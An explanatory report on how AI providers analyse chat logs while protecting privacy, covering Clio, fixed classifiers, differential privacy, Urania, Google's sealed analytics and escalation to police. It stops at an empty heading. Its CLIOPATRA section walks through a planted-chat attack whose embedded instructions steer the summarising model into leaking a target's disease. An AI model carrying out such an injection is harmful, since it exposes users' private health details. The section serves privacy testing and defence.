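Clio can also look for problems that nobody has predicted. Anthropic ran it after the October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's American elections. For the elections, a model first picked out chats related to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered only those. Most were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Most of the activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules forbid, including writing campaign material.

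A third use is to check the safety classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its chats that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The clusters where they disagreed were more useful for finding errors. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. The classifiers had also often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation.

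This comparison treats Claude's rating as the truth. That is a fair approximation, since Claude and human raters ranked 200 chats in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.84). But if Claude and the classifiers both miss a harm, the comparison will show no problem in the cluster that contains it.

### When staff can trace a cluster to accounts

Anthropic has two versions of Clio, and only the research version has all four privacy layers. The safety version omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, because a spam operation may involve only a few accounts and an investigator may need to know which website it promotes. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that a small number of authorised staff can link results from the safety version to individual accounts.

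If a cluster in the safety version looks suspicious, designated members of the safety team can review the accounts and read chats flagged for breaking the rules. Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster, which is sensible because even a well-named cluster contains some chats that don't belong in it. For example, a journalist's question about how spam networks choose keywords could easily end up in the same cluster as the spammers' chats.

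The results of a research run cannot be traced to accounts, but they can still start an investigation. When the aggregated results show violations of the rules, Anthropic passes them to its safety team, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The team could then presumably search for the same activity with the version that links results to accounts.

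The small cluster from the drug trial in Ghent would remain in the safety version, and the people allowed to see it could also find out who the patients are. A provider can reduce this exposure by filtering chats for a particular risk before clustering them, as Anthropic did for the elections, but it is then less likely to find a risk it had not thought of.

### OpenAI's fixed categories

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified messages without anyone on the team reading them. Software removed identifying details, and five classifiers built on language models labelled the messages. One classifier separated work from other uses. The longest list of labels had 333 categories, mostly taken from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in their jobs.

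Marta's question would probably count as "Asking" in one scheme and as health advice in another. Unlike a careless summary, a label can't include her doctor's name. It shows at most which of 333 categories her message was assigned to.

Labels become more revealing when someone combines them with outside information. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, researchers wanted to compare people's use of the chatbot with their jobs, but a label linked to the only vet in a small town might identify the vet. They used a data clean room, a secure environment that holds the linked records and lets researchers see only the results of approved queries. Nobody on the research team had direct access to an individual's employment data, according to extracts from the paper. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that the queries returned results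 only for groups of at least 100 users.

The study found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. According to OpenAI's announcement of the results, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% were about getting something done and 11% were self-expression. Because the categories stayed the same, the researchers could follow each one's share over time.

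Researchers who use a fixed classifier can't learn much about uses for which it has no category. If people began asking ChatGPT to speak as a parent who had died, for example, the classifier might file these chats under role-play or self-expression. That category's share would rise slightly, and the researchers wouldn't know why. Clio might put the chats in their own cluster if there were enough of them.

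Fixed labels aren't always precise either. United Nations University notes that automated classifiers can make mistakes, especially with nuanced or multilingual conversations, and people do not always agree on the right label. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (Zhang, Kim and Deng, 2025) measured agreement on 100 public chats that people and a model had sorted by topic. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.58 on average between two people and 0.62 between a person and a model. The model was about as good as another person, but the boundaries between topics were unclear. Trends can still be reliable if that ambiguity stays constant, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

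| | Clio's clusters | Fixed categories |
|---|---|---|
| What the method can discover | Uses that nobody thought to ask about | Growth or decline in known uses |
| What it tends to miss | Rare uses, and the second subject of a mixed chat | New uses that have no category |
| Comparison between months | Unreliable | Possible if the classifier stays the same |
| Main privacy risk | A description that gives away too much | Small groups, especially in linked data |

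Fixed categories and clusters work better together. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude” (2026)* recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to find out what each category contains.

### Categories that change between runs

A provider that wants to know whether its model still serves people well has to compare one period with another. Clio's clusters are a poor basis for this, because two runs on the same chats produce different clusters. The model that writes the summaries may word them differently the second time, which can split one topic in two or merge several small ones.

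Suppose Marta's cluster has 312 chats in March. In October, Clio forms two clusters instead. One keeps the old name and has 190 chats about side effects, and the other has 170 about whether to stop taking a medicine. An analyst who looked only for the old name would report a fall of 39%, although the total had risen by 15%.

The names can also make things look worse than they are. The instructions tell Claude to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to find fault when asked to look for it. Anthropic warns that ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each chat and do not allow the answer "nothing", Claude will report a fault every time.

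A more serious problem for judging alignment is that the 2024 accuracy tests covered what chats were about, but not how Claude behaved or how the user felt. Questions about behavior and feelings are the ones that would show whether people are coming to harm. Researchers also can't open the chats, so they have trouble noticing when a badly worded question has produced nonsense. Anthropic's own researchers spend weeks refining their questions. Outside researchers in a 2026 pilot tested theirs on public chats first, but some questions that worked there still gave misleading results on Claude's users.

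Fixed categories remove much of this instability. Anthropic uses O*NET tasks in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai had fallen from 24% of conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. Seasonal changes can still be mistaken for lasting ones. In the same edition, coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break.

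Each earlier report had drawn on about a week of chats, but for the June edition Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling some conversations every day. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A single week in April would therefore have been unrepresentative of the spring. Daily samples also let a provider compare one April with the next.

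Even with daily sampling, the provider can't produce statistics on a new category for past periods, because it can run the new classifier only on the chats it still has.

### Harms too rare to form a cluster

A harm that occurs in one chat in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a sample of a million. If the minimum cluster size is 30 accounts, Clio will not report it. Anthropic sometimes merges clusters that are too small, so the ten chats might end up in a larger cluster whose name does not describe them. The company also plans to raise its minimum sizes substantially to protect privacy, which will hide more of the rare cases.

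The safety version turns off the minimum but can still miss rare misuse, because k-means will probably put ten similar chats among a million in a neighbouring group. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Filtering a larger number of chats first can help. A cheap model could search ten million chats for one described harm for roughly $3,300 at 2024 prices, and could find about 100 cases. But if the model wrongly flagged one harmless chat in 1,000, it would add about 10,000 false cases, so a stronger model would have to check every flagged chat, as in the study of disempowerment by Sharma and colleagues. The provider would also have to know which harm to describe.

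### Following people over time

A rate for all users cannot show what happens to individuals. If 2% of chats show emotional reliance every month, those chats may come from the same people, who are getting worse, or from new people each month, who soon recover.

Clio cannot distinguish these cases because each study draws a new random sample from its own period. Sampling this way also helps protect privacy, since someone trying to identify a user would gain little by combining two studies of different samples. Anthropic says it would have to revisit its privacy assessment if it began following people over time.

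Anthropic has tried some substitutes. The March report compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, or about 3 points more likely when both groups were doing the same kind of task. They may have learned to use Claude better, but they may also have been more skilled to begin with, and early users who found Claude useless or harmful had probably left. Claude also judged whether the conversations were successful. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see people who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude.

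For the June report, Anthropic surveyed a random sample of users and linked their answers to their use of Claude. The final sample had about 9,700 people, with up to 20 sessions from each. Those who handed whole tasks to Claude most often were just as likely as others to say that they were learning more. Anthropic points out that they could be wrong, since people can lose a skill without noticing. Only 12% of the sample were women. The sample also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, so it provides little information about occasional users or people whose use is tapering off.

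Interviews let a provider follow people who agree to take part. If someone joins more than one of Anthropic's interview studies, the company may compare their answers over time and combine them with summaries of how they use Claude. This comes closest to what a provider needs to notice harm that develops slowly, provided that people who are struggling agree to be interviewed.

### Missing business users

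The 2024 Clio paper reported results only from individual users of Claude's free and Pro plans. The ChatGPT study also left out business and education accounts, as well as users under 18 and anyone not logged in. Neither study could therefore show how a model was responding to a bank's customers or a school's pupils.

Leaving out businesses can make even the consumer figures misleading. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. Much of the programming had moved to tools that use the API. A researcher who saw only the consumer chats might have concluded that programmers were losing interest in Claude.

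Anthropic's Economic Index now includes API traffic, which Anthropic (2026) says comes mostly from businesses. This fills part of the gap, but an API request is not always comparable to a chat. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, and the classifier may count each as a separate task. The index also covers only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so it leaves out a hospital that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud. The version of Clio used for safety excludes trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR).

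## Testing whether the statistics reveal private information

When Clio's developers tested it in 2024, they found no private information in its final cluster descriptions. But the test used ordinary chats, and nobody was trying to extract private information. Researchers have since built attacks on this kind of system, and others have built systems with mathematically provable privacy protection, though the results are somewhat less detailed.

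### Planted chats that expose a real one

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack by an outsider who plants chats. The attacker already knows a few facts about someone, for example that he is 47 and has trouble breathing, and wants to learn which disease he discussed with a chatbot. The attacker can open accounts and read the published cluster descriptions, and knows which models the system runs and the minimum size for a published cluster.

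Suppose the provider drops any cluster with fewer than 50 chats. The attacker writes 49 chats that resemble what the man probably wrote, so that the clustering algorithm is likely to group them with his. Each also contains instructions meant to survive the first summary and make the second model mention the disease in the cluster's description. If the man's chat ends up elsewhere, the planted chats are one short and the provider drops the cluster. If the cluster appears, it has a 50th chat, which is probably his. The minimum size is meant to hide each person's chat among other people's, which doesn't work when the attacker wrote the others.

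The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They ran it on 1,000 real chats from a public collection called WildChat, plus one medical chat that Claude had written about an invented patient. They did this for 100 medical chats, one at a time. The attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom. Claude could guess the disease from those facts alone for 22% of the patients.

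In the most cautious version of the attack, the attacker names a disease only if a published description matches the known facts. The results depended heavily on which company's models ran the copy.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Patients for whom the attacker names a disease | Share of those answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
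| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The paper's main figure of 65% comes from the Qwen models, which Clio's prompts were not designed for. The 17% for Claude is a better estimate for Anthropic's system, though even that copy used a newer summarising model because Anthropic had retired the original. When the attacker had a language model read the descriptions, and guessed whenever they didn't help, the success rate with Claude rose to 39%, but some of those correct answers were lucky guesses and the attacker could not tell which.

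Private information begins to leak in the first summary. Claude Haiku 3 kept the disease in 49% of its summaries and the patient's age in 22%. Keeping the disease hardly broke Clio's instructions, which do not mention illnesses, and a health study without diseases would be useless. The researchers also tested 100 programming chats that contained a secret key for an online service, and extracted the key from 56 of them. The attack was easier because those users had asked for the key to appear exactly as written.

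The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines called CLIOPATRA a "new and clever take on an old attack" on the blog Ted is writing things. Specialists have known for decades that a minimum group size fails against someone who can add members to the group. Raising the minimum from 50 to 500 would force the attacker to plant 499 chats, and requiring a minimum number of accounts would force them to open more accounts. Both changes would make the attack harder but still possible.

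Fixed categories, like those in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, should be harder to attack because they have no free-text description to manipulate. Annamalai and colleagues argue that fake accounts could still defeat a rule that each group must contain 100 users. Someone who controlled 99 accounts in a group of 100 could subtract their own answers from the total to find the remaining person's. The researchers outline this attack but have not tried it.

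### Larger samples and Anthropic's reply

Clio usually analyzes far more than 1,000 chats, so the researchers repeated the cautious attack on larger samples, giving the attacker five symptoms instead of one. With the Claude models, the attacker identified the disease of 26% of patients in a sample of 1,000 chats, 8% in a sample of 10,000 and 2% in a sample of 100,000. The rate fell because the planted chats are less likely to share a cluster with the target in a large sample. The attacker's answers were still always right, so even the largest sample did not protect two of the 100 invented patients.

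When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic commented on its feasibility, acknowledged the risk and described defences it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive details at both summary stages and tighter limits on who can use Clio. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic called planting chats possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant chats or what question Anthropic was studying. The planted chats would also have to be selected in random sampling and get past automated and human review.

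Random sampling is probably the best of these defences. Suppose a provider handles 100 million chats during a study and samples 250,000, or one in 400. An attacker would have to plant about 20,000 chats to get 49 into the sample. The companies that collected 16 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts could easily do that. But the target's chat would have only a one in 400 chance of being sampled, however many chats the attacker planted. Given the attack's 2% success rate, the chance of learning a chosen person's disease would be about one in 20,000.

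The attacker also can't control exactly how many planted chats the provider draws. If it draws 50 or more, the cluster appears whether or not the target's chat is in it. The model that describes the cluster reads only a random selection of summaries. If the cluster holds 1,000 planted chats and the model reads 50 summaries, there is about a 5% chance that the target's is among them.

The attacker's odds would be much better if a study took every chat about one rare disease instead of a small random sample. Annamalai and colleagues also point out that Anthropic now lets outside researchers design studies, so those researchers and their acquaintances could know the question in advance. The outside experts who audited Anthropic's results in 2026 could not have tested for this, because they received only finished clusters. Anthropic can reasonably argue that the attack is impractical against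 its large random samples today, but a provider that used Clio's design on a few thousand chats a month could not make that argument.

### What automated checks miss

Clio's last defence is the model that audits the descriptions. The researchers gave this auditor 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease. It removed none of them and gave the top rating to more than half. Using a stronger model as the auditor did not help.

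The auditor's judgment was reasonable by its own standard. A description of a man of a certain age with a common illness fits thousands of people, so a stranger could not identify him. But the attacker already knows who the man is and wants to learn his illness. An auditor that reads one description at a time can't tell what the reader already knows, or that 49 of the 50 chats are fake.

A simpler test is to plant secrets in conversations and look for them in the output. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and put made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in about 60% of them. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters containing planted strings leaked at least one. Only about 3% of the planted strings leaked, but a single leaked string is enough to expose somebody.

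Mehta then suppressed clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and ran software that deletes anything resembling an email address, a phone number or a planted string. This stopped all the leaks and reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. However, the software was set up to recognize the planted strings, which a provider could not do for its users' secrets. The test also counted only exact copies, so a summary mentioning "the only vet in the village" would not have counted as a leak. Clio writes new descriptions instead of quoting chats, so the result of 50 out of 52 shows the risk of quoting more than it estimates how much Clio leaks.

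Names are harder to filter than phone numbers because they have no fixed format. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. Albanir, for example, is a rare Brazilian name that a model may mistake for Albania. Eleven of the 12 models they tested recognised at least 96% of common American first names, but the models recognised only 59% to 87% of the ambiguous names. Newer models generally did better. Human volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a selection that models often got wrong.

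The researchers then gave Clio's summarising prompt some chats in which a user wanted a text paraphrased. The ambiguous names leaked into 3.9% of the summaries. When the user also asked to keep the name's spelling, the rate rose to 18.2%, apparently because the summarising model followed a request meant for the chatbot. Names resembling minerals leaked most often, at 35%. The auditor gave those leaks an average of 3.35 out of 5, above the pass mark of 3. These leaks were in summaries of single chats, and most would probably disappear when Clio describes a whole cluster. But they suggest that people with unusual names get less protection, even when nobody is attempting an attack.

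### A guarantee that does not depend on the attacker

Testing can show that one attack fails, but someone may later think of a better one. Differential privacy adds random noise to the published results, which limits what any attacker can learn from them about one person, whatever else the attacker knows.

Let *M* be the procedure that turns chats into a published result. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in that one of them includes a certain person's data, and for any set of results *E*:

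Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

Here e is about 2.718. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the odds of a result, and smaller values protect better. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance, such as 0.00001, for cases where that limit fails. If δ is zero and ε is 1, no published result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with Marta's data as without it. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that her chat was in the data could raise that estimate to at most 23% after reading the report. With ε = 0.1, the estimate could rise to at most 10.9%.

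To decide how much noise to add, the provider works out the sensitivity of the result, which is the most that one person's data can change it. If the provider counts at most one conversation per user, adding or removing a user changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. If it counts up to 20 conversations per user, the sensitivity is 20. The provider has to discard any conversations over the limit, since otherwise one person could change the count by any amount.

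The usual noise for a count comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides:

probability density of noise *x* = (1 / 2*b*) × e^(−|*x*| / *b*), where *b* = sensitivity / ε

Suppose the true count is 165 with Marta and 164 without her. Removing her moves the centre of the curve by 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/*b*). With a sensitivity of 1, this limit is e^ε, the most the definition allows.

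The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × *b*. When ε and the sensitivity are both 1, that is about 1.4, and the noise falls between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time. A count of 165 would therefore usually come out between 162 and 168. This hardly matters, because a count that size already varies by about 13 by chance in sampling. A count of 5 would usually come out between 2 and 8, which is too wide a range to be much use.

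A higher limit on conversations per user makes changes harder to detect. In the earlier example, a provider wanted to notice a rise from 165 cases to 220. If it allowed 20 conversations per user, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 28 in each count and about 40 in the difference, so the provider could easily mistake a rise of 55 for noise. With one conversation per user, the noise in the difference would have a standard deviation of only 2.

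Differential privacy also protects against planted chats, because its definition covers every possible dataset, including one that an attacker has mostly written. Suppose the provider adds noise with ε = 1 to each cluster's size before comparing it with the minimum of 50. The cluster would appear about 18% of the time if it held only the attacker's 49 chats, and 50% of the time if it also held the target's chat. If the cluster appears, the attacker learns something but can no longer be sure that the target's chat is in it.

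### The noise also hides small groups of abusers

The guarantee weakens gradually for groups of accounts. If one account can change the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε, three accounts working together can change it by at most a factor of e^(3ε), ignoring δ. That is a factor of about 20 when ε is 1 and about 1.35 when ε is 0.1.

Suppose only three accounts ask how to make a certain poison, and the provider investigates whenever the noisy count is 3 or more.

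| | Chance of an investigation if nobody is asking | Chance if three accounts are asking |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 2.5% | 50% |
| ε = 0.1 | 37% | 50% |

With ε = 0.1, the count is nearly useless as an alarm. With ε = 1, it would catch the group half the time, but a provider that watched 1,000 such categories, most of them empty, would also get about 25 false alarms in each report. Lowering the threshold would catch more groups but also cause more false alarms.

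No setting of differential privacy can expose three poisoners while hiding three patients on a drug trial, because the protection doesn't depend on why people are asking. It can still reveal a spam network of 1,000 accounts, since noise of one or two won't hide a group that large. It makes more sense to use differential privacy for statistics that many people will see, and to look for small groups of abusers in a separate system with strict limits on access.

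### Urania

There is no obvious way to add noise to a written description, so a group at Google Research adds it before the model writes anything. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a system that works like this:

1. As in Clio, models summarise each chat and turn the summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means produces cluster centres that don't depend much on any one chat. The software assigns each chat to the nearest centre.
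3. The software adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that appear too small.
4. For a sample of chats in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per chat from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common.
5. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, without seeing any chats or summaries.

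Marta's cluster might produce the keywords "medication", "side effects" and "dosage". Her doctor's name could not appear, because it isn't on the list of allowed keywords. The list has to come from public data or from a private procedure that drops rare words. Otherwise, it could reveal that somebody had used a rare word. The last step, writing the description, can't weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses only protected results. An attacker could still plant instructions in a chat, but the model that writes the description would never read them.

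The total ε is the sum of the values for each step. Counting keywords in 1,000 clusters uses no more ε than counting them in one, because each chat belongs to a single cluster. Liu and colleagues ran the system on a public collection of chats and measured how many topics it recovered from the output of a simplified Clio without noise. The ε totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

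| The researchers' name for the setting | Total ε | Most that one chat can change a probability, ignoring δ | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million-fold | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million-fold | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 3,000-fold | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 150-fold | 8% |

With no noise, Urania recovered 91% of the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of the four settings to about 300 at the strongest. The researchers mostly blame the drop on the private clustering step, which puts many centres where there are no chats, so a better algorithm might recover more. They could not tell which topics disappeared. This is a serious gap for a provider looking for new harms, because the missing topics could be the unusual ones it most needs to see.

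Language models that compared the two systems' summaries chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But when a model scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The researchers suspect that human judges would notice the loss of detail more than the models did.

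Even the "high privacy" setting permits a 150-fold change in probability, so the formal guarantee is weak, but the noise can still help in practice. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with ε = 25, at which the guarantee means almost nothing. With the Claude models, Urania sometimes named a disease at random, so only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, 65% were right with Claude and 100% with Qwen.

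Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation separately. If someone has 20 conversations about the same illness, the total ε for that person could be 20 times as high. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as unfinished work.

Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote CLIOPATRA, Urania and the study of names. Google's researchers have some interest in showing that a competitor's filters are weaker than their own mathematical methods. But Anthropic published Clio's prompts, so others can repeat the attacks.

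### Google's sealed analytics

Differential privacy limits what the published results reveal, but users still have to trust the company to add the noise and not to look at the chats first. Google lets outsiders check both by combining differential privacy with trusted execution environments, the sealed hardware described earlier. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how Google uses this combination in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones.

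If a user has agreed to help improve the app, the phone may encrypt a transcript and upload it with a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service gives the decryption key only to those programs, and both the service and the programs run in sealed hardware. A small language model assigns the transcript to a topic, such as a business meeting or a note to self. Another program counts the topics and adds noise, and Google receives only the noisy counts. The code is public, and the phone uploads a transcript only if the key service and the list of programs appear in a public log.

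Google's analysts can change the question the model answers as often as they like. Even if someone asked whether a transcript mentioned Marta's bankruptcy, the result would be only a noisy count, and Marta could add at most a small amount to it. This is a big advantage over Clio, where a badly chosen question can create a privacy risk.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes how the key service also limits how many times anyone can use an upload. The service stores its record of past uses with the decryption keys, so an operator who wiped the record to get more answers would destroy the keys too.

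Even choosing the limit on each person's contribution can leak information. Suppose the software sets the limit at the 83rd percentile of the number of topics per person. An attacker who wants to know whether Alice's upload has one topic or two could add 82 fake uploads with one topic and 17 with two. The limit, which is the 83rd of the 100 values, would then be 1 if Alice has one topic and 2 if she has two. Google's system therefore adds noise when choosing the limit, and uses separate uploads for choosing it and for counting.

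Lagzdin and Ramage describe the system's guarantee as ε = 1 per user for the Recorder results, while Cheu and colleagues say that it protects one upload. These guarantees are equivalent only if each user uploads once in the period covered, which the team running the analysis has to arrange. Cheu and colleagues also acknowledge that the hardware may leak information through the length of encrypted files, a program's running time or its pattern of memory use. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a related design that adds cryptographic protection, so that privacy depends less on the hardware. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the sealed approach from counting to training models.

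Recorder is a good first case because the transcripts start on people's phones. A chatbot provider normally has the text on its own servers, so sealing only the analysis would protect users from curious analysts but not from the rest of the company. Recorder's topics, like other fixed categories, would miss a new kind of harm. Google plans to add private clustering, but this would reintroduce Urania's problem of losing topics.

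### How to test a system before publishing its results

A provider should first write down whom it is protecting against. Anthropic borrows the term "motivated intruder" from British regulators for a competent person who will use any public source to identify someone. It assumes this person also has the best AI models and knows how Clio works. A useful test should also include an attacker who can plant chats and one who already knows the target, because CLIOPATRA depended on both abilities.

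The provider can then run a copy of the system on public or artificial chats that contain planted secrets. The secrets should include unusual names and combinations such as a village and a rare illness, and some of the artificial users should ask for a detail to stay exactly as written. Testers must look for paraphrases of the secrets as well as exact copies. The people who build the filters should not know what the secrets look like, or they will build filters that catch the planted secrets but little other private information.

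The test also needs to be large enough to rule out all but a low leak rate. If a provider finds no leaks in *n* independent trials, it can be about 95% confident that the true leak rate is below 3/*n*. Chats in the same cluster share a description, so the provider should count each cluster, not each chat, as a trial. Mehta's protected version had no leaks in 32 clusters, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a provider would need to find no leaks in about 3,000 clusters containing secrets. At 50 chats per cluster, that is 150,000 chats, which would cost about $73 at Clio's 2024 prices.

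The next test uses simulated attackers. The provider runs the system many times, including a target's chat in half of the runs, and the attacker tries to identify those runs or work out what the chat said. The provider should compare the attacker's score with the score from guessing without the published results, such as the 22% in CLIOPATRA. It should also test with as many chats as its real studies use, because a design that is fairly safe with 100,000 chats may be unsafe with 1,000.

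A weak attack can make almost any system look safe. Liu and colleagues tried a simple one on Urania and on their simplified Clio, which was unprotected. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, so even the unprotected system seemed to leak little. The provider should therefore pay people to improve the attack after they have seen how the defences work, and repeat the test whenever it changes a model. In CLIOPATRA, changing only the models moved the attack's success rate from 17% to 65%.

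If a provider claims that its system is differentially private, the same runs can expose a programming mistake. Suppose an attacker detects the target in 60% of the runs that include the chat and in 5% of those that don't. The ratio is 12, so ε must be at least ln 12, or about 2.5, if δ is negligible. If the provider had promised ε = 1, the attacker should have detected the target in at most about 14% of the runs that include the chat. With enough runs to rule out luck, the provider would know that its software did not meet the guarantee. A failed attack would not prove that the software was correct.

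The provider also has to consider what readers can work out by combining its published figures. Anthropic gives the example of a report on a cluster of 100 conversations, with 70% in the "low" frustration category and 29% in "medium". The report omits the "high" category because it is too small, but readers can subtract to find that it contains one conversation. Similarly, if a provider publishes a count of 312 chats in a category, deletes one user's chat and publishes a corrected count of 311, readers can tell that the deleted chat was in that category.

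Noise prevents this only if the provider limits how often it answers. If a dashboard showed the same count with fresh noise each time someone refreshed it, the average of 100 readings would have an error of about 0.14, which is small enough to recover the exact number. The provider should save the first noisy answer and show it every time. Each new question about the same people can reveal more about them, and the simplest way to limit this is to add up the values of ε and stop answering at a fixed total, called a privacy budget. The budget has to include internal dashboards and failed runs that somebody looked at, as well as published reports.

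Suppose a provider publishes one count a month at ε = 1, with one conversation per user. For someone who uses the chatbot all year, ε could total 12, which allows a 160,000-fold change in probability. If the provider instead sets an annual budget of 3, ε is 0.25 each month and the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.7. That is still small compared with the counts, so the rise from 165 to 220 would remain visible.

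If the provider wants to ask ten questions a month, each gets 0.025, and the noise grows to about 57, a third of the count. The provider would have to drop some questions or include more people. With ten times as many users, the count would be about 1,650 and the noise would still be 57.

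## Acting when a signal points to one person

Noise and minimum group sizes stop analysts from identifying individuals. But a provider sometimes needs to identify a user who seems about to attempt suicide or attack someone. It then has to decide who reads the chat, whether to ban the user and whether to tell anyone outside the company. Most alarms about rare harms are false, so these decisions mostly affect people who were never at risk or dangerous.

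### From a flag to the police

Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers and other automated systems flag an account or conversation. A trained reviewer then considers the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. In that investigation, staff rate the risk against set criteria and may consult mental-health experts. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

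Few cases go that far. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company can also warn users or limit their accounts, depending on how severe the violation is and whether they have broken the rules before, and users can appeal by email. For businesses that use Private Safety Processing or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, their own staff do most of the investigating.

OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. In August 2025, it said it did not automatically refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. ChatGPT points them to a helpline instead. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive a notice if reviewers see signs of acute distress, but cannot read the chats. OpenAI has also announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact to receive such notices.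 Letting the user choose makes sense because the nearest relative may be the cause of the distress.

Anthropic has published less about when it would contact the police. Its protocol for suicide and self-harm relies on automated detection and a banner with helplines, and does not mention calling relatives or emergency services. If somebody outside the company reports a concern about a user, staff assess how specific and imminent the risk is. Anthropic may also give police a user's data in response to an emergency request if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

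Anthropic's consumer privacy policy of July 2026 lets it share personal data with authorities or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for any of four purposes, according to *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical essay on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) describes the change as adding "clarity". The essay objects that a good-faith belief has replaced the need for a warrant. This objection is stronger when there is time to get a warrant, which there may not be in an emergency. OpenAI (2025) also applies a good-faith test, but only where there is a danger of death or serious physical injury.

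| Date | Provider | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Announces that it "may" refer imminent threats against others to the police |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI | Introduces parental controls, with notices to parents in rare cases |
| By February 2026 | OpenAI | Can refer a user who has not mentioned a target, means and time |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | States that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, without the "may" |
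| July 2026 | Anthropic | Adds the good-faith clause to its consumer privacy policy |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Announces stricter answers after warning signs, and plans to end chats fixated on violence |

Bans are far more common than referrals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000, or about 11%. A year earlier, Anthropic had granted about 3% of a much smaller number of appeals. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so these figures are weak evidence of how well Anthropic judges threats of violence. Outsiders also can't tell how many wrongly banned people never appealed.

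### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

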